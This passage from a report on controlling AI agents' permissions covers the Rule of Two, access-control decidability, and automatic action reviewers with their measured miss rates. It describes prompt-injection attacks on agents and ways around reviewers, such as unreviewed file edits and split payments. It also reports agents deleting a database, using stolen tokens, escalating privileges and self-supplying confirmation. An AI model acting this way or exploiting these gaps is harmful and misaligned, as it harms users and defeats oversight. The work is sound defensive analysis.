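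Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) argue in *Who Governs the Machine?* that companies' access-management software was not designed to evaluate changing combinations of tools and permissions. As a result, organisations unknowingly decide which combinations to accept when they grant access at deployment.

### The lethal trifecta and the rule of two

Some combinations of permissions are dangerous because a language model can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from those someone has hidden in a web page or an email, and it may follow either. Planting such text is called prompt injection. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three things that together let an attacker steal data this way: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Willison calls these "capabilities", but they concern what an agent can reach, so they belong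 in a permission inventory.

A single tool can supply all three. Willison describes a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that let an agent read public bug reports, read private code and publish proposed changes. Anyone could file a bug report telling the agent to copy the private code into a public proposal. By June 2025, Willison had collected dozens of similar attacks on commercial products. Vendors had fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route through which the data left, but they can't do that for customers who combine tools from several suppliers.

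In October 2025, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a design rule. It lists three properties:

- **A:** The agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** The agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** The agent can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something outside the model, such as a file, a booking or a bank balance. An agent should have at most two of these properties in one session, and if it needs all three, a person must supervise it or some other reliable check must be in place. The name comes from a rule for programmers working on Chromium, the software behind Google's browser. According to Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, that rule dates from 2019 and forbids combining untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

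Meta illustrates its rule with an email assistant. An attacker uses a spam message to tell the assistant to send back the private contents of the user's inbox. The developer can prevent this by removing any one property. The assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, or work in a test environment with no private data. It could also send messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked them.

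Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, recommended a version of the rule in February 2026. Its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* presents the rule as a minimum threshold and concludes that organisations should not allow an automatic email responder with all three properties. The AEPD interprets the third property broadly. Its examples include changing the agent's long-term memory and copying sensitive information to another store inside the organisation, neither of which sends anything outside. The AEPD also warns that the rule concerns only cybersecurity. An agent could satisfy the rule and still break data protection law, for example by using more personal data than it needs.

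The case for limiting permissions is stronger if filters can't stop prompt injection. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, reports that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The developers of most of these defences had reported near-zero attack success rates. Nasr and colleagues succeeded more often because they kept adapting their attacks to each defence, as a real attacker would.

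### How one permission changes the class

A company could set an agent's risk class by how many of the three properties it has, with the top class for agents that have all three. The invoice agent begins with two, since it reads text written by suppliers (A) and handles confidential prices and bank details (B). It lacks C as long as an accountant checks every draft, the cloud machines stay isolated and the extraction service sends files nowhere else.

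Now a user connects the mailbox. Permission to read it exposes the agent to more outsiders and more private data, but the agent already had A and B, so its class stays the same. Permission to send messages adds C and moves the agent into the top class. A supplier could hide a line in an invoice telling the agent to email last month's invoices to an outside address, and the agent could now do so.

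Sending email is not especially dangerous by itself. An agent that could only send email, and took its text only from its owner, would be little more than a mailing program. A reviewer who assessed the sending permission on its own could reasonably approve it for both agents, but the permission would give the invoice agent the last of the three properties.

Removing a permission doesn't always undo its effects, because the model's context window still contains what it read earlier in the session. If the invoice agent reads a malicious invoice and then loses access to the folder, it may still follow the invoice's instructions, and it will still have any bank details it saw. A and B therefore last until the session ends, or longer if the agent saves notes for later sessions, while C ends when the agent can no longer act or communicate.

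This means the order of grants matters. Meta accepts that an agent can change configuration safely within a session, such as when it starts by using the internet (A and C) and then gains access to internal systems while losing the ability to communicate (A and B). The reverse order would be unsafe, because an agent that had read internal files and then went online would have all three properties, even if the company had first withdrawn its access to the files. The agent's class should therefore depend on what it has read during the session as well as on its current permissions.

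### What the rule misses

Counting properties treats every pair as equally acceptable, which Willison soon disputed. In a comment in *New prompt injection papers*, posted as simonw (2025), he pointed out that untrusted input and the ability to change state can cause harm even without private data. For example, an agent that can read and delete public bug reports might follow malicious instructions in one report and delete the rest. Willison did not see how to add an exception for this pair and keep the rule simple.

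The rule also ignores how much damage an action can do. Editing a lunch calendar and paying a supplier both count as changing state. A company would need to record the severity of each operation separately, including whether anyone can undo it and how much money it can move.

A larger gap is that Meta's rule targets prompt injection, which does not appear to have been involved in any of the seven security incidents from 2025 and 2026 described earlier. The coding agent at PocketOS deleted a live database while trying to fix a problem, and the OpenAI model that used a stranger's test tokens was trying to finish its task. Meta says the rule is not sufficient against agent mistakes or excessive privileges. A buyer could therefore use the rule to identify one dangerous combination, but would still need least privilege to limit the harm from an agent's own errors.

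### Can a reviewer work out future permissions?

An inventory of an agent's permissions describes one moment. If a reviewer could also work out every permission the agent might gain later, the classification could cover those too, and a mid-task grant would never make it out of date. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied this problem in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), where they created a simple model of access control and asked whether anyone could predict where permissions would spread.

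The model is based on an access matrix. Each row is a subject, meaning an active party such as a user or a program, and each column is an object, such as a file. Subjects also count as objects, since one program can hold rights over another. Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. A small part of the invoice agent's matrix might look like this:

| | Invoice folder | Ledger | Sub-agent |
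|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | own, read | read | none |
| Agent | read | draft | own |
| Sub-agent | none | none | none |

Commands change the matrix. Each command first checks that certain rights are present and then carries out one or more of six basic operations: entering or deleting a right, creating or destroying a subject, and creating or destroying an object. A "share" command might check that the clerk owns the folder and then enter "read" in the sub-agent's cell. A "start sub-agent" command would create a new row and column and record that the agent owns the new sub-agent. The parties can run commands in any order.

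Harrison and colleagues call a right "safe" if no sequence of commands can add it to a cell of the matrix that didn't already contain it. They suggest removing trusted subjects from the matrix before testing for safety. Otherwise, a right would usually count as unsafe simply because its owner can give it away. With the clerk removed, the test is whether the remaining parties could spread the right among themselves.

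A buyer approving an agent asks the slightly different question of whether that particular agent could gain a particular right it lacked when approved. Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, distinguish several versions of safety, including this one. The 1976 definition compares each cell with its contents immediately before a change, so it would count restoring a deleted right as a leak. Comparing the cell with its initial contents avoids that odd result.

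### Why no general procedure exists

Harrison and colleagues proved that the safety question is undecidable, which means that no procedure can answer it correctly for every set of commands and every starting matrix. Tripunitara and Li showed that the buyer's version is undecidable too.

The proof uses Turing machines, simple mathematical models of computers that read and write symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time. At each step, the machine's current state and the symbol it is reading determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. Computer scientists already knew that no procedure can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed how to build any Turing machine out of permissions.

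One subject represents each tape cell, and each subject owns the next, which keeps the cells in order. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell, and another right marks the machine's position and current state.

For example, suppose the tape contains W, X, Y and Z, and the machine is in state *q* at the second cell. The second subject therefore holds the rights X and *q* over itself. Suppose the machine's rule is to replace X with Y, move left and enter state *p*. The matching command checks that the second subject holds X and *q* and that the first subject owns it. It then deletes X and *q*, gives the second subject Y and gives the first subject *p*. If the machine runs past the last cell it has used, another command creates a new subject.

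The commands can only copy the machine's moves, so the right that stands for the final state appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. A procedure that could always decide whether a right will appear could therefore also decide whether any given Turing machine will finish, which no procedure can do.

No company would design its access rules this way, but the proof requires only commands that check for rights, change them and create new subjects. Agents that start cloud machines and sub-agents use similar operations. The result would hold even if every party were an ordinary program whose code the reviewer had read, so it doesn't depend on language models being unpredictable.

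Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* notes that the question remains undecidable even if no one can remove rights. Forbidding the creation of new subjects and objects makes it decidable, because the matrix then has only finitely many possible states, but Harrison and colleagues proved that the question is still very hard to answer in general. Similarly, a company that capped the number of its sub-agents and machines would have a correct procedure for answering it, but the procedure might be too slow to use.

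Despite the proof, people can still show that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare this to ambiguity in programming languages. No single procedure can determine, for every grammar, whether it is ambiguous, but language designers can choose a type of grammar for which a test exists. Designers of agent systems can similarly choose simple access rules. Zhu and Wang do this by limiting their scheme for resources that agents acquire to types of acquisition whose outcome software can decide.

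### Systems that reviewers can analyse

Harrison and colleagues also identified a case in which a procedure can always determine whether a right can leak: when each command performs only one basic operation. A command then can't both create an object and grant rights over it, which greatly limits the use of new objects to spread rights. This limits the length of the shortest sequence of commands that leaks a right, so a computer can try every sequence up to that length.

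Tripunitara and Li found that the original proof wrongly assumed that deletions never matter, but they corrected it and confirmed the result. The problem is NP-complete when the commands can vary, so no known method is fast in every case. Single-operation systems are also unrealistic, as Harrison and colleagues admitted. Even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations, as does creating a cloud worker and giving it an identity.

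The take-grant model is more useful. According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in 1976 whose security a computer can decide in linear time, so doubling the size of the system roughly doubles the work. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) gives a linear-time test.

The model achieves this by fixing the rules. As Bishop, in *Applying the Take-Grant Protection Model*, explains, it represents a system as a graph. Each party or resource is a point, and an arrow from one point to another shows which rights the first has over the second. Two rights are special, called "take" and "grant". There are four rules for changing rights:

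1. **Take:** If X has the take right over Y, X can acquire any right that Y has over something else.
2. **Grant:** If X has the grant right over Y, X can give Y any right that X has over something else.
3. **Create:** X can create a new party or object and have any rights over it.
4. **Remove:** X can give up any of its own rights over something.

Only subjects can apply these rules. A file can hold rights, for example because someone saved a key in it, but it can't act.

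### An agent, a folder, a key and a sub-agent

Suppose the invoice agent can read everything in the shared folder, which gives it the take right over the folder. The folder contains the payments key, so the folder has the take right over the key. The key carries the right to make payments. The agent can also delegate to a sub-agent, so it has the grant right over the sub-agent. The sub-agent can already send email because the company uses it to remind suppliers about missing documents. The sub-agent has no rights over the agent.

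Seven steps are enough for the agent and sub-agent to share all of this:

| Step | What happens | Who gains what |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent takes the folder's right over the key | The agent can take rights from the key |
| 2 | The agent takes the payment right from the key | The agent can make payments |
| 3 | The agent grants the payment right to the sub-agent | The sub-agent can make payments |
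| 4 | The agent creates a scratch file | The agent has take and grant rights over the file |
| 5 | The agent grants the sub-agent its grant right over the scratch file | The sub-agent can put rights in the file |
| 6 | The sub-agent puts its email right in the scratch file | The file holds the email right |
| 7 | The agent takes the email right from the scratch file | The agent can send email |

In practice, "putting a right in a file" means saving a password or key there. In the first three steps, the agent finds a key, uses it and passes it on. In the last four, the agent can also gain the sub-agent's email access, even though the company allowed delegation only from the agent to the sub-agent. Bishop restates earlier results showing that whenever the take or grant right connects two cooperating subjects, in either direction, each can gain every right the other has. Subjects linked in this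 way form an "island" with a common pool of rights.

Direction does matter for passive objects such as the folder and key, because they can't cooperate. The agent can gain the right to make payments only because each arrow points from the agent towards the key. Deleting the key from the folder would stop both the agent and the sub-agent from making payments, as long as nobody had used the key yet.

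Removing the agent's ability to delegate might not be enough. Suppose the company removes it but lets the sub-agent write to the invoice folder. The sub-agent can create a drop box and leave a right in the folder that lets the agent put things in the box. The agent can then use that right to put the payment right in the box, where the sub-agent collects it. So if one agent can write to a place that another can read, they can pass rights in both directions. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face used their package store in a similar way.

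All seven steps assume that the agents cooperate. The sub-agent couldn't obtain the payment right by itself, because it has no rights over the agent, the folder or the key. Even a reviewer who trusts the agent would be safer keeping it in the graph, because a malicious invoice could cause it to cooperate. If the reviewer removed it, as Harrison and colleagues suggest for trusted agents, they could conclude that the sub-agent is safe.

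Bishop also describes when a party can "steal" a right, which means gaining it without any original holder giving it away. By that definition, the invoice agent can steal the payment right. This fits the original story, in which nobody decided to give the agent the key.

The test gives a correct answer only if the graph is complete. A reviewer who didn't know about the payments key would wrongly conclude that the agent could never make payments. To allow for keys that someone might save later, the reviewer could add every employee who can write to the folder. The graph would then show that the agent could reach any credential those employees hold, which in many companies would include almost everything. Leaving out employees because they are trustworthy would hide the risk that they expose a credential by accident. The team at PocketOS, for example, never meant to give its coding agent a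 token that could delete a database.

A list of official access rules would also omit software flaws, such as the one OpenAI's agents exploited to gain administrator rights over the package store. The take-grant model can't express many ordinary policies either, such as letting an agent share read access but not write access, or requiring a manager's approval. A reviewer would have to ignore those conditions and assume that the permission can be transferred.

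### Classifying by the worst case

Ignoring the conditions makes the analysis less precise, but it can only overestimate the permissions an agent could gain. This is safe because the reviewer needs a set that includes all of those permissions, even if it also includes others.

Let *P* be the permissions the agent has now, *R* all those it could ever reach, and *U* a set the reviewer knows to contain everything in *R*. Adding a permission can never remove one of Meta's three properties, so:

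class(*P*) ≤ class(*R*) ≤ class(*U*)

If the class of *U* is acceptable, no later grant can raise the agent's risk, by this measure, above what the company has accepted. If the class is unacceptable, the reviewer still doesn't know whether the agent is dangerous, because *U* may include permissions the agent could never obtain. No one can calculate *R* in every case, because the problem is undecidable, but a suitable *U* always exists, even if it has to be every permission in the system.

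Classifying an agent by everything its user is allowed to do is safe if the company can enforce the rule that an agent may not do more than its user. But it puts most office workers' agents in the top class, because these workers receive email from outsiders, read confidential files and can send messages. Imagine a company with 40 agents that run under their users' accounts. One summarises the canteen menu and another pays suppliers, but all 40 are in the top class, so the security team can't use the classification to decide which agents to check first. If the company then requires human approval for all 40, people will probably start approving requests without reading them, as Singapore's regulator IMDA warns.

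The company can reduce the problem by making *U* smaller. It could give each agent its own account and use the approval envelope, a list of the permissions the agent may ever receive, as the upper bound. The envelope suggested earlier for the invoice agent allowed read-only access to one mailbox, two low-privilege cloud workers, and sub-agents that can't use email. Even with all these additions, the agent would have only A and B if the workers had no internet access. The company could approve it once in the middle class, and connecting the mailbox during a task wouldn't change its class.

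Such a bound on an agent's permissions is of little use unless software checks each new grant and refuses any that would exceed it. The software must also handle missing information. Zhu and Wang require theirs either to assume the broadest access that an unknown setting could allow or to reject the resource.

Classifying an agent by a plain list of permissions can still be too cautious. Suppose the envelope allows the agent to read sensitive files during some tasks and to publish web pages during others. The upper bound contains both permissions, so an agent that also handles outside text goes into the top class. Zhu and Wang's policies can instead allow a party either permission but not both. The reviewer can then classify each permitted set separately and use the higher result, which here would be the middle class. To satisfy Meta's rule, however, the software would have to enforce the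 restriction for a whole session. Otherwise an agent could read the files, give up that permission and then publish what it had read.

### How permissions grow in practice

Few companies set such a limit, if Microsoft's July 2026 guidance describes common practice. The guidance warns about read-only roles that gradually gain write access, and about teams that give an agent an owner's or administrator's role to get a pilot running, then never reduce its permissions once it works. Temporary access without an expiry mechanism causes the same problem, because it lasts until somebody remembers to remove it.

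If an agent receives five temporary permissions a month and one in five never expires, it will have twelve extra permissions after a year. An agent that started with four permissions would then have sixteen, and the number of possible groups of three would rise from 4 to 560, making them much harder to check by hand. With Meta's properties, reviewers don't have to examine every group. They can mark each permission with the properties it gives the agent and see whether all three appear somewhere on the list.

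Microsoft's guidance is better evidence of how this problem arises than of how common it is, because Microsoft sells software for managing permissions and doesn't say how often they grow in this way. Kurtz and Krawiecka also describe agents accumulating access over time. They cite estimates that non-human identities, such as service accounts and agents, outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1 in company systems, and if that is roughly right, manual reviews will miss a lot.

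Besides permissions that expire, Microsoft recommends reviewing access regularly, removing unused permissions, and using tools that analyse an agent's combined permissions. Teams should practise revoking access before they need to. They should also not share passwords or keys between agents, because replacing a shared key may interrupt every agent that uses it.

The guidance also calls for mandatory re-approval when a workflow changes "materially", but does not define that word. A company could require re-approval whenever an agent gains a new property under Meta's rule or a more damaging operation than any it already has. The invoice agent could then get access to a second folder of old invoices without re-approval. Permission to browse any website would require re-approval, even if the user requested it only so the agent could look up a supplier's address.

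## Does classifying each action solve the problem?

A permission inventory records a single right to send email, which covers both a reminder to one supplier and a message that gives a stranger last month's invoices. Action-based classification can separate the two because it assigns a risk class to each operation just before it runs. It can also classify an operation that uses a tool or credential nobody had considered at the time of the approval, which makes it attractive for agents that gain access while they work.

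### From a proposed call to a decision

A language model uses a tool by writing a request that names the tool and its arguments, such as an email's recipient and text. The program around the model carries out the request. A checker placed between the two can read the request, grade the likely harm, and allow it, block it or ask a person.

The company with the invoice agent might grade each call like this:

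| Proposed action | Reversible? | Amount | Data involved | People affected | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a ledger entry | Yes | None moves | One invoice | Nobody outside the company | Allow |
| Email a supplier about a missing purchase order | No | None moves | An order number | One supplier | Allow |
| Email 300 invoices to an unknown address | No | None moves | Prices and bank details | Every supplier in the batch | Block |
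| Pay an invoice | Rarely | $4,800 | Bank details | One supplier | Ask a person |

Both emails use the same tool and neither can be recalled, so the checker has to weigh the four grades together. To work out which EU laws apply to an agent, Nannini and colleagues use similar factors: the agent's field, its external actions and whose rights those actions affect.

An action's arguments can be misleading. An agent could write harmful commands into a file and then ask only to run the file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company instructs its checker to judge what such a file would do, even if the request looks harmless.

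### Who labels a tool as dangerous?

Labels supplied with a tool can make its actions easier to classify. Under the Model Context Protocol, a developer can mark a tool as read-only, meaning that it changes nothing, or as destructive, meaning that it may delete or overwrite something. Client programs should assume that an unlabelled tool is destructive.

The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires clients to distrust these labels unless they come from a trusted server. This is because a server can mark a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway, as the protocol's maintainers explain in a blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Even an accurate label describes only one tool, so it can't show that combining that tool with others is dangerous.

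Many tool authors supply no labels. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found none on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. Of the 194 servers that offered any tools, 72 labelled every tool and 122 labelled none. Written tool descriptions aren't reliable either. In a sample of 2,214 servers, *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) found that 9.93% of tools had descriptions that didn't match their code.

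Clients often ignore the labels as well. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of 41 open-source applications and developer kits that run agents. In 39 of them, a destructive label did not change how the software handled an ordinary call, and 32 had no approval step by default. The paper also estimates that 90% of destructive tools in the protocol's official registry have no confirmation step of their own.

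Some tools ask for confirmation but accept it from the model. Yao and colleagues built a test tool that deleted a note only if the call included "confirm=true", then planted an instruction to delete a second note that the user had not mentioned. In one set of runs, the planted text didn't mention "confirm=true", but the models still added it themselves in 127 of 169 attempts.

Yao and colleagues paired sampled destructive tools with 25 applications and found no enforced human approval in 60.7% of the pairs. If every application asked a person before using any tool not labelled as safe, that share would fall to 5.4%. But the share of pairs in which people have to approve a harmless tool would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

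### Do people read the prompts?

Coding agents give the best evidence because they have asked for permission this way the longest. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but they reject 39% of the plans it shows them. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

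Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. Each tester did coding work in a test environment without knowing what the study measured. Partway through, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts, a pattern known as approval fatigue.

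Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers had refused only six of the commands it let through. Using both would have stopped 943, so the human check added very little. However, the testers had no projects of their own at risk, and an engineer guarding a live database would probably take more care. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption, but it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

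People who tire of prompts also switch them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Kaptein and colleagues add that a person who approves one request judges only that action. The agent may already have broken a rule before making the request, or an attacker may have led it to make the request through a series of harmless-looking steps.

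### Replacing the person with a model

Two widely used coding agents now send many of these decisions to a second model. Anthropic's version, called auto mode, became the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes that a later release extended it to every plan.

In auto mode, reading files and editing files inside the project folder need no review. Most other actions go to a classifier, a separate language model that first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, erring towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reviews the action again and writes out its reasoning. Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but withholds the agent's explanations and the tools' output. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to allow an action, and keeps most planted instructions from reaching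 the classifier.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, a person takes over. The classifier also reviews each task the agent hands to a sub-agent. Without that check, whatever reviewed the sub-agent's actions would mistake the parent agent's instructions for a fully authorised user request.

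OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside an isolated environment called a sandbox, and its reviewer considers only requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After those denials, the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

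### How often do automatic reviewers err?

A reviewer can miss a harmful action or block a legitimate one. Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for their own reviewers, measured mostly on staff activity and synthetic cases. Two outside teams used a harder test of 128 software-operations tasks whose instructions are deliberately vague about what the agent may touch. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) applied it to Claude Code in April. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2026) repeated it in November with Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code.

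| Reviewer | Tested by | Sample | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | 52 real actions that exceeded the user's wishes; 10,000 real staff calls | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Codex | Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic harmful actions; real requests that users had approved | 9.7% | 0.9% |
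| Claude Code | Ji and colleagues | 160 reviewed actions from vague tasks | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Claude Code | Yang and colleagues | 24 out-of-scope and 52 authorised actions | 54% | 37% |
| Codex | Yang and colleagues | 84 out-of-scope and 116 authorised actions | 93% | 10% |
| Qwen Code | Yang and colleagues | 35 out-of-scope and 49 authorised actions | 80% | 31% |

The developers' figures are less certain than they look. Anthropic's 17% comes from about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. OpenAI's 0.9% depends on the assumption that every request a user approved was legitimate, but users often approve requests without reading them.

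Vague instructions account for most of the gap between the developers' results and the outside ones. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose. The test's answer key allows deleting only the user's own files, but the agent proposed deleting another person's and the reviewer approved. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions that Yang and colleagues recorded, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so a human colleague could easily have made the same mistakes.

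Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch. On the same recorded actions, the three products' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and their false alarm rates fell to 3% or less. When the agents repeated the tasks from the beginning with the extra sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

Stronger reviewing models didn't reliably help. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more actions with a stronger model than with the default one. Claude Code missed fewer, but only because the stronger model refused to complete its reviews and the product treats a refusal as a block.

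A reviewer therefore needs a written statement of what the agent may touch, which an approval envelope can provide. Action-based classification depends on a good initial approval more than it replaces one. Even the good results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Yang and colleagues took their sentences describing the agent's scope from the answer key, while a company's own description will have gaps.

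Errors had other causes even when the scope was clear. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while its owner's name appears in the output of an earlier search. Claude Code and Qwen Code withhold that output from their reviewers. When a reconstruction of the review process, run on several models, included tool output, the share of job cancellations it missed fell from 60% to 4%. But attackers also plant instructions in tool output, so including it makes the reviewer easier to manipulate.

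The other cause was how Codex combined its two ratings, one for how clearly the user authorised an action and one for how much harm the action could do. In one run, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, then approved 16 of them, usually because the effect was small or reversible. A buyer who wants the scope to be a firm limit has to make sure the risk rating can't override it.

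### An invented example with 10,000 actions

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. Its reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly stops 1% of harmless ones.

- **Misses:** The reviewer catches 9 of the 10 harmful actions and lets 1 through.
- **False alarms:** It stops 1% of the 9,990 harmless actions, or about 100.
- **Real alarms:** It raises about 109 alarms in total, and 9 of them are real, which is 8%.

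If all the alarms go to a person, about eleven in every twelve will be false, and the person may start to approve the flagged actions by habit. Lowering the false-alarm rate to Anthropic's 0.4% would leave about 40 false alarms, but more than four in five alarms would still be false. Harmful actions are so rare here that even a small error rate on harmless ones produces more false alarms than true ones.

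Reviewing 109 alarms is still much easier than reviewing 10,000 prompts. Whether one miss is acceptable depends on the action, because a miss rate counts a deleted scratch file and a fraudulent payment equally.

### Actions that look the same or never reach the reviewer

Grading each action handles some of the invoice agent's five changes well. Once a user connects the mailbox, the checker can grade every email, even though the approval file did not cover email. The checker can also stop a payment made with the key from the shared folder, and Anthropic's default rules block an agent from searching stored credentials for one that works. When the agent delegates a task to a sub-agent, a reviewer can examine that task.

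The supplier's change and the cloud worker are harder to catch because the agent's calls look the same as before. The request doesn't contain the information about the tool or the machine that the checker would need.

An action can also bypass the reviewer. Ji and colleagues found that 36.8% of the actions that changed something were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. When the expected command wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing the file that recorded the system's state. Counting these actions raised the overall miss rate to 81%.

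### Harmless steps that add up to harm

The main objection to grading actions one by one is that several acceptable steps can form a harmful sequence. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) gives the example of five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination. Suppose the law requires a report on any transfer of $5,000 or more. Each payment is below the limit and looks like an ordinary invoice payment, but together they move $24,000 without a report. Splitting payments to avoid a reporting limit is a form of fraud called structuring.

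A more accurate reviewer wouldn't solve this if it considered only the current payment, because each $4,800 transfer is acceptable on its own. Lowering the limit for human approval to $4,000 would catch these five payments, but an agent could then send seven of $3,500.

### Judging the whole history

Kaptein and colleagues propose judging each step together with everything the agent has done so far, an approach they call "policies on paths". Each policy is a function:

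π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

*A* is the agent's identity and registered details, *P* is the path of completed steps, *s* is the proposed step, and Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the step would break the policy. Ordinary access control is the special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action.

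One example policy concerns data leaks. The software records the sensitivity grade of the most confidential data the agent has read so far. When the agent tries to send something outside, the software divides that grade by the highest possible grade. If the invoice agent has read bank details graded 3 out of 4, an outgoing email scores 0.75. The same email would score 0 if the agent had read nothing sensitive.

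The software then combines the policies' scores into the probability that the step breaks at least one:

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…

If a second policy gives the email 0.2, the combined score is 1 − (0.25 × 0.8), or 0.8. This formula treats the policies as independent, so two policies that cover the same danger will make a step look riskier than it is. The organisation decides which scores block a step and which send it to a person.

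Catching structuring would require another policy, such as a running total for each recipient. The second transfer would bring the total to $9,600, and the software could stop it for review. But an agent could make each payment in a separate task or through a different sub-agent, and the shared record that Kaptein and colleagues describe covers only active tasks. The company would have to keep payment totals after a task ends and combine them across agents.

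The policies also need careful wording. Another example policy lets a high-risk agent take an external action only if a human approval appears earlier in its path. Read literally, this policy would allow every later external action in a task once a human had approved one harmless email, which recreates the problem of one-time approval on a smaller scale.

Kaptein and colleagues require each policy to give the same answer for the same inputs, so that an auditor can reproduce a decision. Current automatic reviewers don't meet that standard. When Yang and colleagues ran the same 24 out-of-scope actions through Claude Code's reviewer three times, it missed 13, then 10, then 16.

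Kaptein and colleagues' March 2026 paper proposes a framework but reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how many harmful sequences such policies would catch or how much useful work they would stop. It also leaves open how to set the probabilities accurately and what to do about an agent that can write code to reach a tool without passing through the checker.

### Measuring drift

Marín and Chaudhary, writing in April 2026, also measure whether an agent's overall behaviour is moving away from normal. Their software compares the agent's recent mix of actions with a reference mix using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions differs from another. One common form is:

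*D* = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

Here *p* is the recent share of each kind of action, *q* is its share in the reference period, and Σ means adding the results. Suppose the invoice agent's calls used to be 80% reading, 15% drafting and 5% email, and are now 50% reading, 20% drafting and 30% email. The divergence is about 0.36, compared with 0 if the mix had stayed the same.

The software turns this into a safety margin. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the margin is (0.5 − 0.36)/0.5, or 0.28. The software then calculates a "Viability Index", a weighted average of the margins for safety (weight 0.5), fair treatment of different groups (0.3) and stability (0.2). If the other two margins are both 0.9, the index is 0.59 on a scale from −1 to 1. The software also fits a straight line to the last 50 values to predict when the index will reach zero. If the index is falling by 0.01 at each check, it will reach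 zero in 59 more checks.

An average can hide a serious problem. If the safety margin fell to −0.2, the index would still be a healthy-looking 0.35, so Marín and Chaudhary also have the software check each margin separately.

The index also fails to detect the five transfers. In Marín and Chaudhary's worked example, the index stays in its safe range throughout the attack, and a separate program that looks for suspicious sequences blocks the final operation. That program can detect only patterns that somebody has described to it. If it cannot recognize the pattern until the fifth transfer, the first four, worth $19,200, will already have gone through.

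Marín and Chaudhary wrote the software but tested it only by working through two attack scenarios mathematically and comparing its features with published lists of agent failures. They left measurements on real agents for later work, so the software's rates of misses and false alarms are unknown.

Drift may be more useful as a reason to review an approval. If a user connects a mailbox and the invoice agent starts sending a lot of email, the divergence will rise even if every message is acceptable. The software can respond only by tightening its limits or stopping the agent, so a person would have to decide whether the new behaviour is legitimate and, if so, update the reference. Drift would not reveal a single wrong payment among a hundred correct ones, because the mix of actions would stay the same.

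## How can new access be checked before an agent uses it?

An action checker can read an agent's request for a cloud worker but can't tell from it which identity the worker will have. Permission to create or buy something therefore isn't enough to decide whether the agent may use the result. Zhu and Wang call this the "post-fulfillment activation gap" and propose a second decision after the provider has delivered and before the agent gains any access.

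Large cloud providers already make part of this distinction. Amazon's cloud separates permission to launch a machine from permission to give it a particular role. Google Cloud customers need permission to act as a service account before they can attach it to a machine. But each provider's rule covers only its own resources. Zhu and Wang want one check that also covers accounts, credentials, free services and new agents.

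### From an order to usable access

The check relies on a broker, a program that stands between the agent and its providers and holds a machine-readable approval envelope. Zhu and Wang divide an acquisition into six stages. For the cloud worker that arrives with administrator rights, they would work like this:

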